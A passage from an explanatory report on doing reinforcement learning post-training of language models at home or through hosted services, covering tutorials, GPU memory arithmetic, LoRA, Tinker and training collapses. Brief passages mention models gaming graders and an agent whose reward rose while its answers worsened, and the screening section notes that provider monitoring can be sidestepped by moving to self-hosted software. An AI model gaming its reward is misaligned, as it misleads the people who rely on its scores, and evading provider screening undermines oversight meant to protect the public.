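Free teaching material now covers most of the process. A Hugging Face course reduces GRPO to four steps: collect prompts, write a reward function, choose the settings and start the trainer. Lambert's RLHF Book explains the methods behind those steps and comes with a lecture course. ART has 11 notebooks, documents that mix explanation with runnable code. Their tasks include tic-tac-toe, the word game Codenames and email search, though only four of the notebooks had benchmark results in the August 2026 listing.

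Guides are most useful when they explain what order to do the work in and what went wrong. *How to turn a game into an RL environment*, by the team that built the GeoGuessr agent, advises building the evaluation before training anything. Testing existing models first shows how high a score is possible, how much scores vary by chance and which model is worth training. A beginner who starts with the training script might learn this only after paying for several runs.

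Some courses postpone RL. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) accompanies a live class on building a coding agent. The first two sessions covered imitation of recorded attempts and distillation (learning from a stronger model). This order seems sensible for anyone training a small model.

Guides also go out of date quickly. Lambert and Timbers (2026) said in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that post-training recipes had changed more in the past year than in the previous three. Someone who learns from a 2025 tutorial can still get a working run, but may miss methods that have since become standard.

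### A programmer's first week with RL

In a public diary from June 2026, the programmer Alex Strick van Linschoten, who also wrote *GRPO without the maths*, records what was hard about learning RL. Strick van Linschoten was new to RL but had experience with language models. The first entry, *Off the frontier API* (2026), mentions fine-tuning models that beat GPT-4 at extracting data from documents and co-writing a book about DeepSeek. The reasons for learning RL were the cost of commercial models, privacy, and the risk of losing access to a model overnight.

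The basic idea of GRPO caused little trouble, but deciding when to use it was harder. The question of when RL is worth the extra effort compared with SFT appears in the first entry and again after the entry on GRPO. Guides that begin with a training script rarely help answer it, because they start after the decision to use RL has been made.

In *How to read an RL framework without believing its README* (2026), Strick van Linschoten describes choosing software and at first mistaking Nvidia's NeMo Gym for another library for writing environments. Its main purpose turned out to be connecting other people's environments, agents and trainers. To avoid this confusion, Strick van Linschoten sorted each framework by which of five jobs it did: supplying tasks, providing tools, recording attempts, scoring them or training the model.

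A week after the first entry, Strick van Linschoten had a small working environment built with verifiers (*My first RL environment*, 2026). In its only task, a model reads a military press release and extracts five facts, and the score is the fraction it gets right. The code took a few dozen lines. The model answered once, without tools, and no training had taken place.

Before writing the environment, Strick van Linschoten had tried a halfway step between SFT and RL, in which better attempts count for more during training. One version gave each attempt this weight:

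weight = e^reward ÷ sum of e^reward over all attempts

For four attempts with rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the attempt that scored 0 still got 13% of the total weight because e⁰ is 1, so the model would have learned to imitate it a little. GRPO avoids this by making below-average attempts less likely.

Another example in the same entry has an error that no framework would catch. The model spelled the Afghan province "paktia" correctly, but the answer key had "paktya", so a perfect answer scored 0.8. With enough errors like this, RL would teach the model the misspelling. Someone who knows the subject has to read the data to find them, and the framework doesn't make that any easier.

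### What the software leaves to its user

Installation can still take days. Ostermann, in *Setting up a local RL environment in 2026*, describes spending three days on a browser environment before writing any training code. A common problem is that the environment and the trainer need different versions of the same library. Kolavi and colleagues warn that installing the two together can therefore break the trainer. Running the environment as a separate server avoids the conflict, but the user then has to maintain the server.

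The instructions also fall behind the code. Hugging Face's release list for *TRL* shows 17 releases from version 1.0, at the end of March 2026, to version 1.12. The tutorial *Training with GRPOTrainer* uses a setting called `max_prompt_length`, which TRL's configuration no longer includes, so the script would stop with an error. Anyone used to programming can fix that in minutes. A mistake in TRL's manual is harder to notice. Its example of training on mathematics and programming together labels the programming tasks "code", but the reward function checks for "coding". Anyone who copied the example would give the model no reward for programming.

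Many examples and defaults also suit short, single answers better than agents. Brown complained in 2025 that open RL software had not moved beyond questions about mathematics and code. TRL has since added proper support for agents, but its 256-token limit remains.

Knowing which setting to change when a run goes badly takes experience. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* suggests adjusting the learning rate if the loss won't fall, but the starting value it gives is for SFT and is 20 times TRL's default for GRPO. The loss is also a poor measure of progress in GRPO, because the positive and negative advantages in each group largely cancel out. A beginner who followed the tip during an RL run could therefore make a large change to the learning rate without good reason.

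Hugging Face acknowledges that people still judge training runs largely by feel. In March 2026 it announced plans for TRL to print specific warnings. One, for example, would appear when the scores in a group barely differ and would suggest revising the reward function. This warning could save a beginner days of confusion, but they would still have to work out whether the tasks were too hard, too easy or wrongly scored.

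## How does reinforcement learning fit on a consumer graphics card?

Most of the projects described so far ran on data-centre GPUs with at least 40 GB of memory. Gaming cards have less. The RTX 5090 has one of the largest memories, which NVIDIA lists as 32 GB, and many people own cards with 12 or 16 GB. A run stops with an error if it needs more memory than the card has, so memory largely determines which models an amateur can train at home.

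### The sum for a 7-billion-parameter model

Each weight usually takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so 7 billion weights take 14 GB. Training also needs a gradient for every weight, a number that gives which way and how strongly to change the weight to improve the result. Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into changes, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares.

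| What the GPU holds | Bytes per weight | Total for 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32 bits each | 8 | 56 GB |
| All of these | 16 | 112 GB |

The 32-bit copy preserves the small changes that RL makes to the weights. At TRL's default learning rate, one step changes a weight by roughly 0.000001. In the usual 16-bit format, the available values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so a weight of that size would round back to its previous value.

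RL needs more memory than this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL post-training, points out that a training step also has to hold the activations, the inference engine and the engine's cache. Activations are intermediate results that the trainer keeps to compute the gradients. The cache, called the KV cache, stores what the engine has already computed about earlier text so that it doesn't have to process that text again for each new token. If the engine has its own copy of the weights, that adds another 14 GB, bringing the total to 126 GB before the model generates any text. This is about four times what an RTX 5090 holds.

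According to *What Broke & Why*, an 80 GB card has comfortable room for full training of a 14-billion-parameter model alongside its inference engine. At the standard 16 bytes per weight, training that model would need 224 GB, so the claim can only be true if training uses far fewer bytes per weight.

### Training a small addition

LoRA avoids most of the 112 GB by leaving the original weights alone. For each weight matrix W, it uses

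W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × BA

where W stays frozen, B is a tall matrix with only r columns, A is a wide matrix with only r rows, and α is a fixed scaling number. The number r is called the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain 8,192 at rank 1 and 262,144 at rank 32. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

One layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has seven such matrices, with 218 million weights in total. The added pairs are called adapters. At rank 1, they have 81,920 trainable parameters for that layer and about 2.6 million for all 32 layers, which take 42 MB at 16 bytes each. At rank 32, they take about 1.3 GB. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs roughly 15 GB with LoRA instead of 112 GB, not counting memory for the engine and the text.

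Most of the remaining memory holds the frozen weights, which can be compressed. QLoRA, a variant introduced by Dettmers and three co-authors in 2023, stores them in 4 bits each and trains ordinary adapters on top. Seven billion weights then take about 3.5 GB plus some scaling factors, and the software expands each matrix to 16 bits when using it. Storing weights in 4 bits introduces rounding errors. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the example of storing 3.2 when the nearest available values are 3 and 4, and explains that such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

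NVIDIA says one of its current GPUs can fine-tune a model with up to 40 billion parameters using QLoRA and the Unsloth library. Its test on the RTX 5090 used supervised fine-tuning on example instructions, two at a time. An RL run would also have to fit the inference engine and several long attempts in memory, so the largest model it could train is smaller.

LoRA also lets the trainer and the inference engine share one copy of the frozen weights, since neither changes them. *EpiLoRA* (2026) measured the effect of this and two other memory savings on an L40S, a data-centre card with 48 GB. Storing the frozen weights in 8 bits saved 6.5 GB on a 9-billion-parameter model and 22 GB on a 27-billion-parameter one, enough to train the larger model on the single card. Sharing one copy mostly saved ordinary computer memory, where other systems keep a second copy, and reduced its use from 48–159 GB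 to 7–11 GB. Emptying the engine's cache during each weight update allowed a cache twice as large during rollouts. None of the three measurably slowed training on short attempts. However, one setup with a shared copy scored 3.4 points lower than ordinary 16-bit training, so accuracy still needs to be checked when using these savings.

Offloading goes further by keeping data in the computer's main memory and copying it to the GPU when needed. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2026) combined offloading with 8-bit arithmetic and with recomputing activations instead of storing them, and could train all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB gaming card. LLMQ is general training software, so an RL user would have to generate rollouts separately. Copying also takes time, and a gaming computer may not have enough main memory for the offloaded data.

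People were already doing RL on gaming cards in 2025 with smaller models. *Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB RTX 3080 Ti until it matched or beat some larger models on mathematics tests. NeuralPensieve (2025) used a $300 RTX 3060 with 12 GB to train a model to play text adventure games, which take many turns. Memory was one of the main constraints, and NeuralPensieve learned a lot about efficient code by working around it. A few library settings now replace much of that work.

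### Why so little might be enough

At rank 1, LoRA trains fewer than one parameter for every 2,000 in the layer. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025 with John Schulman as lead author, argues that training so few parameters usually doesn't limit what a model can learn through RL. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because its hosted service, Tinker, is built on LoRA, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company.

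In SFT, each token of an example gives the model about one bit of new information. In RL, the model writes the attempts itself, so only the score adds information about the task. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, however long the attempt is. If two attempts in eight succeed, each score carries about 0.8 bits, and if all eight fail, the scores carry none.

The argument can be made more exact. For each attempt, the training program calculates S, the change in the weights that would make the attempt more likely, and multiplies it by the advantage:

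update = S × advantage

S depends on the model and the text of the attempt but not on how the task is scored. The update therefore can't contain more information about the scoring than the advantage does. If the advantage can take K different values, the update contains at most log₂ K bits of information about the scoring.

Thinking Machines Lab applied this to one of its own experiments, which used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model could learn at most 320,000 bits from the run. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters by the company's rounded count. Earlier research found that neural networks can store around 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would supply 5.3 million bits, and the company predicts that a low-rank adapter would be enough to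 repeat that training.

This shows only that the adapter has enough capacity, not that a product of two thin matrices can express the required change or that training will find it.

### Experiments with adapters

To test that, the company compared LoRA with full training of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, trying many learning rates for each method. It avoided Qwen models here because their makers had already trained them on material that improves their mathematics. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of RL. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B and harder problems, LoRA at several ranks and full training progressed almost identically and scored similarly on competition problems kept out of training. The model also learned the same habits of backtracking and checking its work with either method.

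One piece of advice from these experiments is to put adapters on every layer's matrices, especially those of the MLP, the part of each layer that holds most of its weights. Many earlier users had adapted only the attention matrices, which control how the model relates one token to another. Attention-only adapters did worse even with the same number of trainable parameters, and they also did worse in RL.

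The other is to use a learning rate about ten times as high as for full training, or perhaps fifteen times for runs of under 100 steps. TRL's default suits full training, so a beginner who switches on LoRA and changes nothing else would train about ten times too slowly, and might conclude from the flat reward curve that the task was too hard.

Others have repeated the main result. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the original, reports 500 steps of GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 adapter. The model's average reward on the training problems followed that of full training, and the run used much less memory. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the SFT and RL experiments. It also found that LoRA matched full training on small amounts of data and needed a learning rate about ten times that of full training.

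The Hugging Face guide's successful run allowed 4,096 tokens per response, but its short script for readers to copy doesn't set a limit, so TRL's 256-token default would cut off most of the reasoning. The guide also recommends batches of fewer than 32 because LoRA performs less well with large ones, which Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated with SFT. In RL, however, small batches make it more likely that an update teaches the model nothing.

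Training a small model with LoRA can cost very little. In April 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California released Tina, a family of 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models. They made these by applying RL with LoRA to a model already trained on R1's answers. The best version solved 43% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition and cost about $9 to train and evaluate.

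These comparisons and the Tina models all concern reasoning in a single response, mostly in mathematics. The evidence for agents is less direct. Hugging Face's GeoGuessr player improved with LoRA, and OpenPipe's ART software trains agents with it, so adapters can teach a model to use tools. But the GeoGuessr project didn't also train all of the model's weights for comparison, so we don't know whether doing so would have made the player more accurate.

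The best evidence from agent tasks comes from *Is One Layer Enough?* (Hong, 2026), which used a different method. It trained one layer of a model at a time and kept the others frozen. Training a single layer could recover most of the improvement from full RL and sometimes exceeded it. This held across seven Qwen models, three RL algorithms and tasks that included mathematics, code and agent decision-making. The most useful layers were usually in the middle of the model. For a layer of the size counted above, the gradients, the 32-bit copy and Adam's averages would take about 3 GB, so this method would also fit on a gaming card. The result suggests that the changes RL makes are small and concentrated for agents too, although it isn't a test of LoRA.

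*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for this. The gradient from any one token is a rank-1 matrix, and the overall gradient is an average of such matrices. That can't be the whole explanation, because an average of many different rank-1 matrices can have a high rank. Gradients in SFT are also averages of rank-1 matrices, yet SFT needs larger adapters.

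### Updates of a few bytes

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a trained update could be. Their method, TinyLoRA, breaks each weight matrix into its component directions and uses the strongest two. It trains a few numbers, which many layers can share, to control how these directions are recombined through fixed random patterns. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on school-level word problems, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%, as expected from the one-bit argument.

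The gain is probably smaller than it looks. Another set of results in the same paper has the untrained model scoring 88.2% on those problems, so training 13 parameters would add less than four points. The two scores for the untrained model may differ because the tests prompted it or read its answers differently. The gain is clearer on harder problems. Across six mathematics tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full training.

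Other models needed larger updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained 6.5 points from training 196 parameters and 22.3 from full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already contain the knowledge it needs, so training only has to change its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. They also say their findings may not extend beyond mathematics.

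If that explanation is right, an agent that has to learn something truly new, such as the invented query language in andrewlngdn's project, may need a larger update. Amateurs also have little reason to make the update this small. A rank-1 adapter takes only 42 MB to train, so shrinking it to 26 bytes frees almost no memory on a 32 GB card.

### Where adapters fall short

Adapters that work well for SFT don't always work for RL. *The Path Not Taken*, a 2025 paper by Hanqing Zhu and colleagues, found that RL mostly changes weights outside a matrix's strongest directions. PiSSA, a LoRA variant designed for SFT, starts its adapter from those strong directions. In the paper's RL runs, PiSSA did no better than plain LoRA, and training sometimes collapsed at higher learning rates. This is hard to reconcile fully with the TinyLoRA results, where a model learned mathematics through an adapter that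 also uses the strongest directions. Until someone explains the difference, plain LoRA is the safer choice for a beginner.

An adapter can also run out of capacity. The one-bit estimate assumes a single score at the end of each attempt, and the rank an adapter needs should grow as rewards become more frequent. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts of 50 turns and receives a pass or fail on every turn. Those results contain at most 500,000 bits, which still fit easily in a rank-1 adapter. But if a stronger model grades every token, and each attempt has 5,000 tokens, the limit rises to 50 million bits, about ten times what a rank-1 adapter can store.

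The SFT warm-up that many small agents need has the same problem. A thousand example attempts of 5,000 tokens each can contain about 5 million bits, nearly as many as R1-Zero's entire RL training. Hugging Face accordingly suggests a rank of 256 for SFT and between 1 and 32 for RL. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 700 million parameters and takes about 11 GB of memory to train, so the warm-up can need a larger adapter, and more memory for it, than the RL that follows. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) gives a way to calculate the rank for a given SFT dataset. It also reports that a LoRA adapter stores less per parameter as it grows, so doubling the rank doesn't double what the adapter can learn.

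### Training every weight on one card

In November 2026 it became possible to train all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model with RL on a single RTX 5090, without adapters or offloading. *PocketRL* (Du, 2026) does this by combining two methods.

The first method shrinks the gradients and Adam's averages. Earlier techniques such as GaLore and APOLLO, which *Beyond Dense Adam States* (2026) describes, also keep Adam's averages for a compressed version of the gradient. PocketRL chooses what to keep by looking at each layer's inputs. The reason this works is clearest from *OASIS* (2026), which uses a related method. A layer's gradient is

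gradient = Xᵀ × G

where X holds the layer's input for every token and G holds the error signal for each of its outputs. Every column of the gradient is therefore a mixture of the inputs. If the inputs vary mainly along 256 directions out of 4,096, the gradient does too, and the optimiser can store a sixteenth as much with little loss. PocketRL finds suitable directions with a standard procedure called QR factorisation. Du shows that they preserve far more of the gradient than the random directions used in earlier work.

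The second method replaces the 32-bit copy of the weights. PocketRL stores each weight in 16 bits (2 bytes) and its rounding error in another half byte, so that small changes add up instead of being rounded away. The inference engine uses the same 16-bit weights. A weight and its rounding error together take 2.5 bytes, so 7 billion weights take 17.5 GB, which leaves 14.5 GB of the card's memory for everything else.

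Together the two methods cut memory use by 84%. Du trained a competitive 7-billion-parameter model in under eight hours for $4.71, less than 9% of the cost of comparable models. Four of the same cards can train a model with 27 billion parameters. These results are for RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, and Du doesn't present the $4.71 model as an agent. Training an agent would take more time and memory because of its tool calls and longer attempts.

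For ordinary RL with one score per attempt, PocketRL may not improve much on LoRA, which already matches full training on mathematics tasks. It should help more when adapters have too little capacity, as with dense rewards or a large SFT warm-up.

### What long histories do to memory

The savings so far apply to the weights. An agent's history also takes memory, and it grows with every tool result. Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind andrewlngdn's debugging agent, needs about 57 KB to cache each token of that history. Eight attempts of 256 tokens take 0.1 GB, while eight attempts of 32,768 tokens take 15 GB, as much as the weights. Someone with a 32 GB card can save memory by generating fewer attempts at once, but each training step then takes longer.

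Updating the weights also takes a lot of memory. For one attempt of 32,768 tokens, storing a single set of activations per layer takes about 6.6 GB, even if the software recomputes everything else. The model also produces a score for each of some 152,000 possible tokens at every position. Storing these scores as 32-bit numbers would take another 20 GB unless the software processes the text in pieces. Cui's *MetroRL* calls the memory needed for updates on long outputs prohibitive, and reduces it by reusing results from the inference engine.

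Another solution is to generate the rollouts on a different machine. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes using Apple computers for this, because their large shared memory can hold a model plus the caches of dozens of simultaneous attempts. A data-centre GPU still updates the weights. LoRA makes this setup easier. Dirhoussi (2026) explains in *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* that TRL can now send only the adapter to the inference engine after each update, which at rank 1 is a few megabytes instead of 14 GB. The user must still keep two machines synchronized, which requires some of the engineering that a single card avoids.

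The builder can also shorten the history the agent keeps. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) compared two ways of storing a robot-control agent's history, using 24 attempts with each. One update took 2.43 GPU-hours with a layered memory and 4.00 with a compressed version of the full history. These figures come from a single timing on data-centre GPUs and don't show which kind of memory produced the better agent. Discarding old tool results also saves memory, but the agent may need them later.

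## What do hosted training services take over?

An amateur can avoid the memory problem by paying a company to host the model and do the GPU work. With some services, the customer uploads tasks and a scoring program, and the provider runs the whole training job. With others, the customer writes the training loop and calls the provider's machines only for the steps that need a GPU. Uploading tasks takes less skill, but OpenAI is closing the best-known service of that kind.

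### Uploading tasks and a grader

OpenAI's service trains one of the company's own reasoning models instead of an open-weight one. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer writes a grader, uploads the tasks, starts the job, watches the scores and deploys the finished model. The platform samples several responses to each task, runs the grader on them and updates the weights. A few dozen good examples can be enough to show whether the method helps.

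OpenAI's worked example is a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Each answer consists of a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. Half the score depends on whether the verdict matches the correct one. The other half comes from another language model, which follows written instructions to grade the explanation from 0 to 1.

The customer still has to choose a suitable task. OpenAI advises that experts working separately should agree on the answers, that the model should already succeed sometimes, and that a lucky guess shouldn't earn a high score. OpenAI's own example only partly meets the last condition, because a blind guess at the verdict is right one time in three. The model may also learn to get high scores from the grader for bad answers, so OpenAI tells customers to inspect the answers before using the model.

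This design suits single answers better than agents. To train tool use, the customer lists the tools for each task and writes a grader that scores the tool calls in the response. Unlike an agent, the model doesn't see the results of its calls and then act again.

Few amateurs could use the service even when it was new. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* reported that it was open to verified organisations. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

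OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended. It worked only with o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. Customers used their trained models through OpenAI's service, so they would have lost access to them on the same day. In April, Microsoft (2026) was still expanding its own o4-mini training service to more than 13 data-centre regions.

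### Calling a GPU from a laptop

Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's LoRA-based service, leaves the training loop to the customer, whose Python program runs on an ordinary computer and sends requests to the company's GPUs. In its documentation page, *Tinker*, the company warns that the service is "not a magic black box that makes fine-tuning 'easy'".

Four remote functions do most of the GPU work. For an agent that repairs software, one training step would be divided like this:

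| Part of the step | Where it happens | Tinker function |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a task and prepare the sandbox | Customer's program | None |
| Generate the model's next output | Tinker | `sample` |
| Run the tool call and return the result | Customer's program | None |
| Score the finished attempts and calculate advantages | Customer's program | None |
| Calculate the gradients | Tinker | `forward_backward` |
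| Change the weights | Tinker | `optim_step` |
| Save a checkpoint, when wanted | Tinker | `save_state` |

An attempt with 20 turns needs 20 calls to `sample`. Between calls, the customer's program runs the command the model wrote and adds the result to the text. Tinker returns each token with the probability the model gave it. The program later sends these back with the advantages, and `forward_backward` uses the old probabilities to correct for any change in the model since it generated the text.

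`forward_backward` doesn't change the weights, so a customer can add up gradients from several batches before calling `optim_step`. Another function, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*, sends the new weights to the machines that generate text. Without that call, a program would keep collecting attempts from the old model. Researchers who want to try a new training method can also write their own loss function.

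Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 04* contains a complete GRPO loop for school mathematics problems. It trains Llama-3.1-8B for ten steps, with eight attempts at each of 16 problems per step. In the printed results, the model gets 9 of 128 attempts right in the first step and 10 of 128 in the last, although the tutorial invites readers to watch the accuracy improve. In every step, the model learns nothing from at least half of the problems because all eight attempts at each of them get the same score.

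Ten steps are too few to expect much improvement, and each step used different problems. But a beginner with a faulty reward function could see equally flat numbers, and Tinker would run the calculations just as reliably.

The loop can also contain mistakes that produce no error message. The customer's program has to match every token with its old probability and its advantage, and give prompt tokens an advantage of zero. If one list is shifted by one position, training credits the wrong tokens. Alshehri's alignment bug in the Wikipedia search project may have been this kind of mistake.

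### Tinker's first year

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (October 2026) says that Tinker's first users were AI researchers who already had post-training experience and wanted to avoid managing their own GPUs. At first, then, the service mostly saved work for experts. The company ended the waiting list and opened Tinker to everyone in December 2025 (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker*).

Tinker started with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. The company has since added more than 20, and the models now range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Customers can switch models by changing one name in their program. At 2 bytes per weight, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB, which would take more than 60 RTX 5090 cards to hold.

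Access to large models may matter more to an amateur than the convenience. If a model scores too low for RL to work, as tsnewnami's first candidates did, the amateur can switch to a larger one, although it will cost more to train.

The company also publishes the Tinker cookbook, a collection of training recipes for mathematics, programming, search agents that use tools, forecasting and tasks with several agents. The company wrote it for coding agents as well as people and included special documentation for the coding agents.

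According to the company, business customers have trained models that beat the leading general models at the customers' own tasks, including financial judgement, hardware design and search. The company picked these examples as marketing, and it doesn't report how many customers tried and failed. Even if every example is accurate, they are a poor guide to what an amateur can do, because these businesses have their own experts and data.

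### Similar services and a version to run at home

Other companies now divide the work in much the same way. In Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, the customer writes the loop and the company provides the infrastructure for training models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes software that works with the company's training server and is compatible with Tinker's interface. Baseten offers functions with the same names as Tinker's. A customer should therefore be able to change provider without rewriting much code.

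Two services take over more of the job. The hosted version of OpenPipe's ART also runs the GRPO step, so customers write only the agent and the code that scores its rollouts. *Modern Post-Training* (Brown, 2026), an engineering conference talk, presents Prime Intellect's service, Lab, which hosts sandboxes as well as training and text generation. Customers don't have to run hundreds of sandboxes at once themselves, but someone still has to write the environment.

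Google's *Introducing OpenRL* (2026) announced free software that lets users run code written for Tinker on their own equipment. It runs on a Mac, on Nvidia GPUs or on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. OpenRL began with LoRA training, and it works with the Tinker cookbook's recipes. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) reported in November that Google had donated OpenRL to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after open-source infrastructure software.

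OpenRL users write their own training loop, as they do with Tinker, but they also have to keep the machines running. Google stresses that OpenRL is neither an RL framework nor a managed service. Someone working alone could use it to test a loop on a Mac before paying for GPUs. It helps most in a team where one person can run the cluster for everyone else.

A shared system can also waste less GPU time. In an ordinary RL loop, the GPUs often wait for the environment, as Wang's did. OpenRL can run other training jobs during this idle time. *OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026) describes a system in which many users share one frozen base model, each with a separate LoRA adapter. The system has to keep each user's updates and rollouts separate, but it doesn't need a copy of the base model for each user. This sharing should make it cheaper for a provider to offer very large models to small customers.

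### What the customer still has to do

Outside users have published few detailed results. Many reports are trials by technical teams, such as Ramp's *Post Training Ensemble vs. Singular Model Approaches with Tinker*, in which engineers with early access tested how the variety of training data affects RL. Alshehri's is still the most useful account from an individual because it includes the failures.

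Tinker worked as infrastructure. Alshehri used it from a MacBook to run about 300 updates with 128 attempts in each, or roughly 39,000 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model. The trained agent still performed worse than a rule that matched article titles, and the problems Alshehri found were mostly in the parts a customer controls. The first reward function rewarded the agent for opening relevant articles, and the agent's answers got worse as its training reward rose. Alshehri spent hours adjusting settings and rewards before noticing that the agent was giving useless answers about its own actions.

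The learning rate may have been another problem. Alshehri chose 0.000005 and called it conservative. The company's mathematics tutorial uses 0.00004, eight times as high, for a model of about the same size with the same adapter rank. Alshehri's agent may have learned much more slowly than it could have, but the comparison doesn't prove the choice was a mistake, because the best rate varies by model and task.

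The customer still has some infrastructure work too. Thinking Machines Lab deals with hardware failures, but the customer's program has to stay connected throughout training, which took about 12 hours for Alshehri's first run. Two network timeouts forced Alshehri to restart. One stopped the third run at batch 52, and Alshehri resumed it from a checkpoint from batch 50. A beginner who hadn't saved checkpoints would have lost the whole run.

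One project isn't enough to tell how often Tinker's customers succeed, but a hosted service does remove most of the need to understand GPU memory and distributed systems. The customer still has to choose the tasks, write the reward, pick the settings, work out why a run is failing and test the result. *My first Vibe RL experience* is a first-time user's account of giving much of that work to a coding agent, and it recommends choosing a service that such an agent can operate.

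### Screening, monitoring and terms of use

A provider can refuse a customer, inspect the training data and keep records, but no outside party can do these things when someone trains a downloaded model at home.

For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI automatically screened training and test files before a job could use them. It then tested the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, sexual content, self-harm and advice on committing crimes, and blocked the model if it failed too often in any of them. The platform also recorded prompts, responses and scores from each round of validation. The 13 categories cover what a model writes, but none directly tests what an agent can do with tools, such as whether it can break into a computer.

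Tinker relies more on monitoring and contract terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, allow the company to review customers' activity and data, automatically or by hand, but don't require it to. The company can immediately suspend an account for breaking the rules or creating a security risk. Customers must confirm that they aren't on a US sanctions list or in a country under comprehensive sanctions. The terms also forbid illegal use, hiding one's identity and anything the company considers harmful.

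The company promises not to train on customers' data and to keep it only as long as necessary to provide the service and obey the law. How often it reviews customers' activity isn't public.

Reviewers could learn a lot from Tinker's traffic. The sandbox and reward code stay on the customer's computer, but Tinker's machines generate every command the model writes and receive the tool results as part of the next prompt. Someone training an agent to attack computer networks would therefore leave a detailed record of the attempts. Even a small project like Alshehri's produces tens of thousands of attempts, so most of the reviewing would have to be automatic.

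Monitoring ends when the customer downloads the trained weights, which Tinker allows for many open models. The terms don't require a trained model to pass a safety test before the download. Thinking Machines Lab has stricter rules for the weights of its own models, such as Inkling, released in July 2026. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using them to help create weapons capable of mass casualties, to make cyberweapons or to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. These rules also apply to people who run the weights at home, where the company can't directly see what they do.

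Screening is also easier to avoid now that several systems accept the same calls. If Thinking Machines Lab suspended a customer, they could point the same program at an OpenRL server at home. They would mainly lose access to models too large for their own hardware.

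## Why do training runs collapse, and can a beginner tell?

A run can go wrong without an error message. Sometimes the reward never rises, and sometimes it climbs for a hundred steps and then falls to almost nothing, which practitioners call a collapse. The OCaml runs that ended in comment markers and apologies were collapses. Researchers now understand most of the common causes, but several of them look alike on a chart. The loss, the metric programmers know best from other kinds of training, barely helps to tell them apart.

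### Groups that give no signal

When every attempt in a group scores the same, GRPO has nothing to compare. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this a silent group. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the group has G attempts, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If the model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail is 0.02⁸ + 0.98⁸, or about 85%. The model learns nothing from such a group, although it uses as much GPU time as any other. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups have identical results. Larger groups help, but at a 2% success rate, even a group of 64 has identical results 27% of the time.

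Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With a group size of eight, 44% of groups would give no signal. About 11% of the problems would give no signal at any group size, because the model had solved them in either all or none of its 64 recorded attempts.

When too many groups are silent, the reward chart stays flat from the start. Silent groups also become more common late in a successful run, when the model solves many tasks on every attempt. TRL logs the share of silent groups. If it is high, the average reward shows whether the tasks are too hard or too easy.

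*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced one remedy, dynamic sampling, in which the program keeps generating groups until it has a full batch of mixed ones. At a 2% success rate, it would need almost seven groups for each one it keeps. The paper argues that this needn't slow training, since the slowest responses usually determine how long generation takes. That may be true on a cluster with spare capacity, but an amateur with one GPU and attempts that last minutes would notice the slowdown. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) avoided the extra generation by rewarding varied output instead, which makes unanimous groups less likely.

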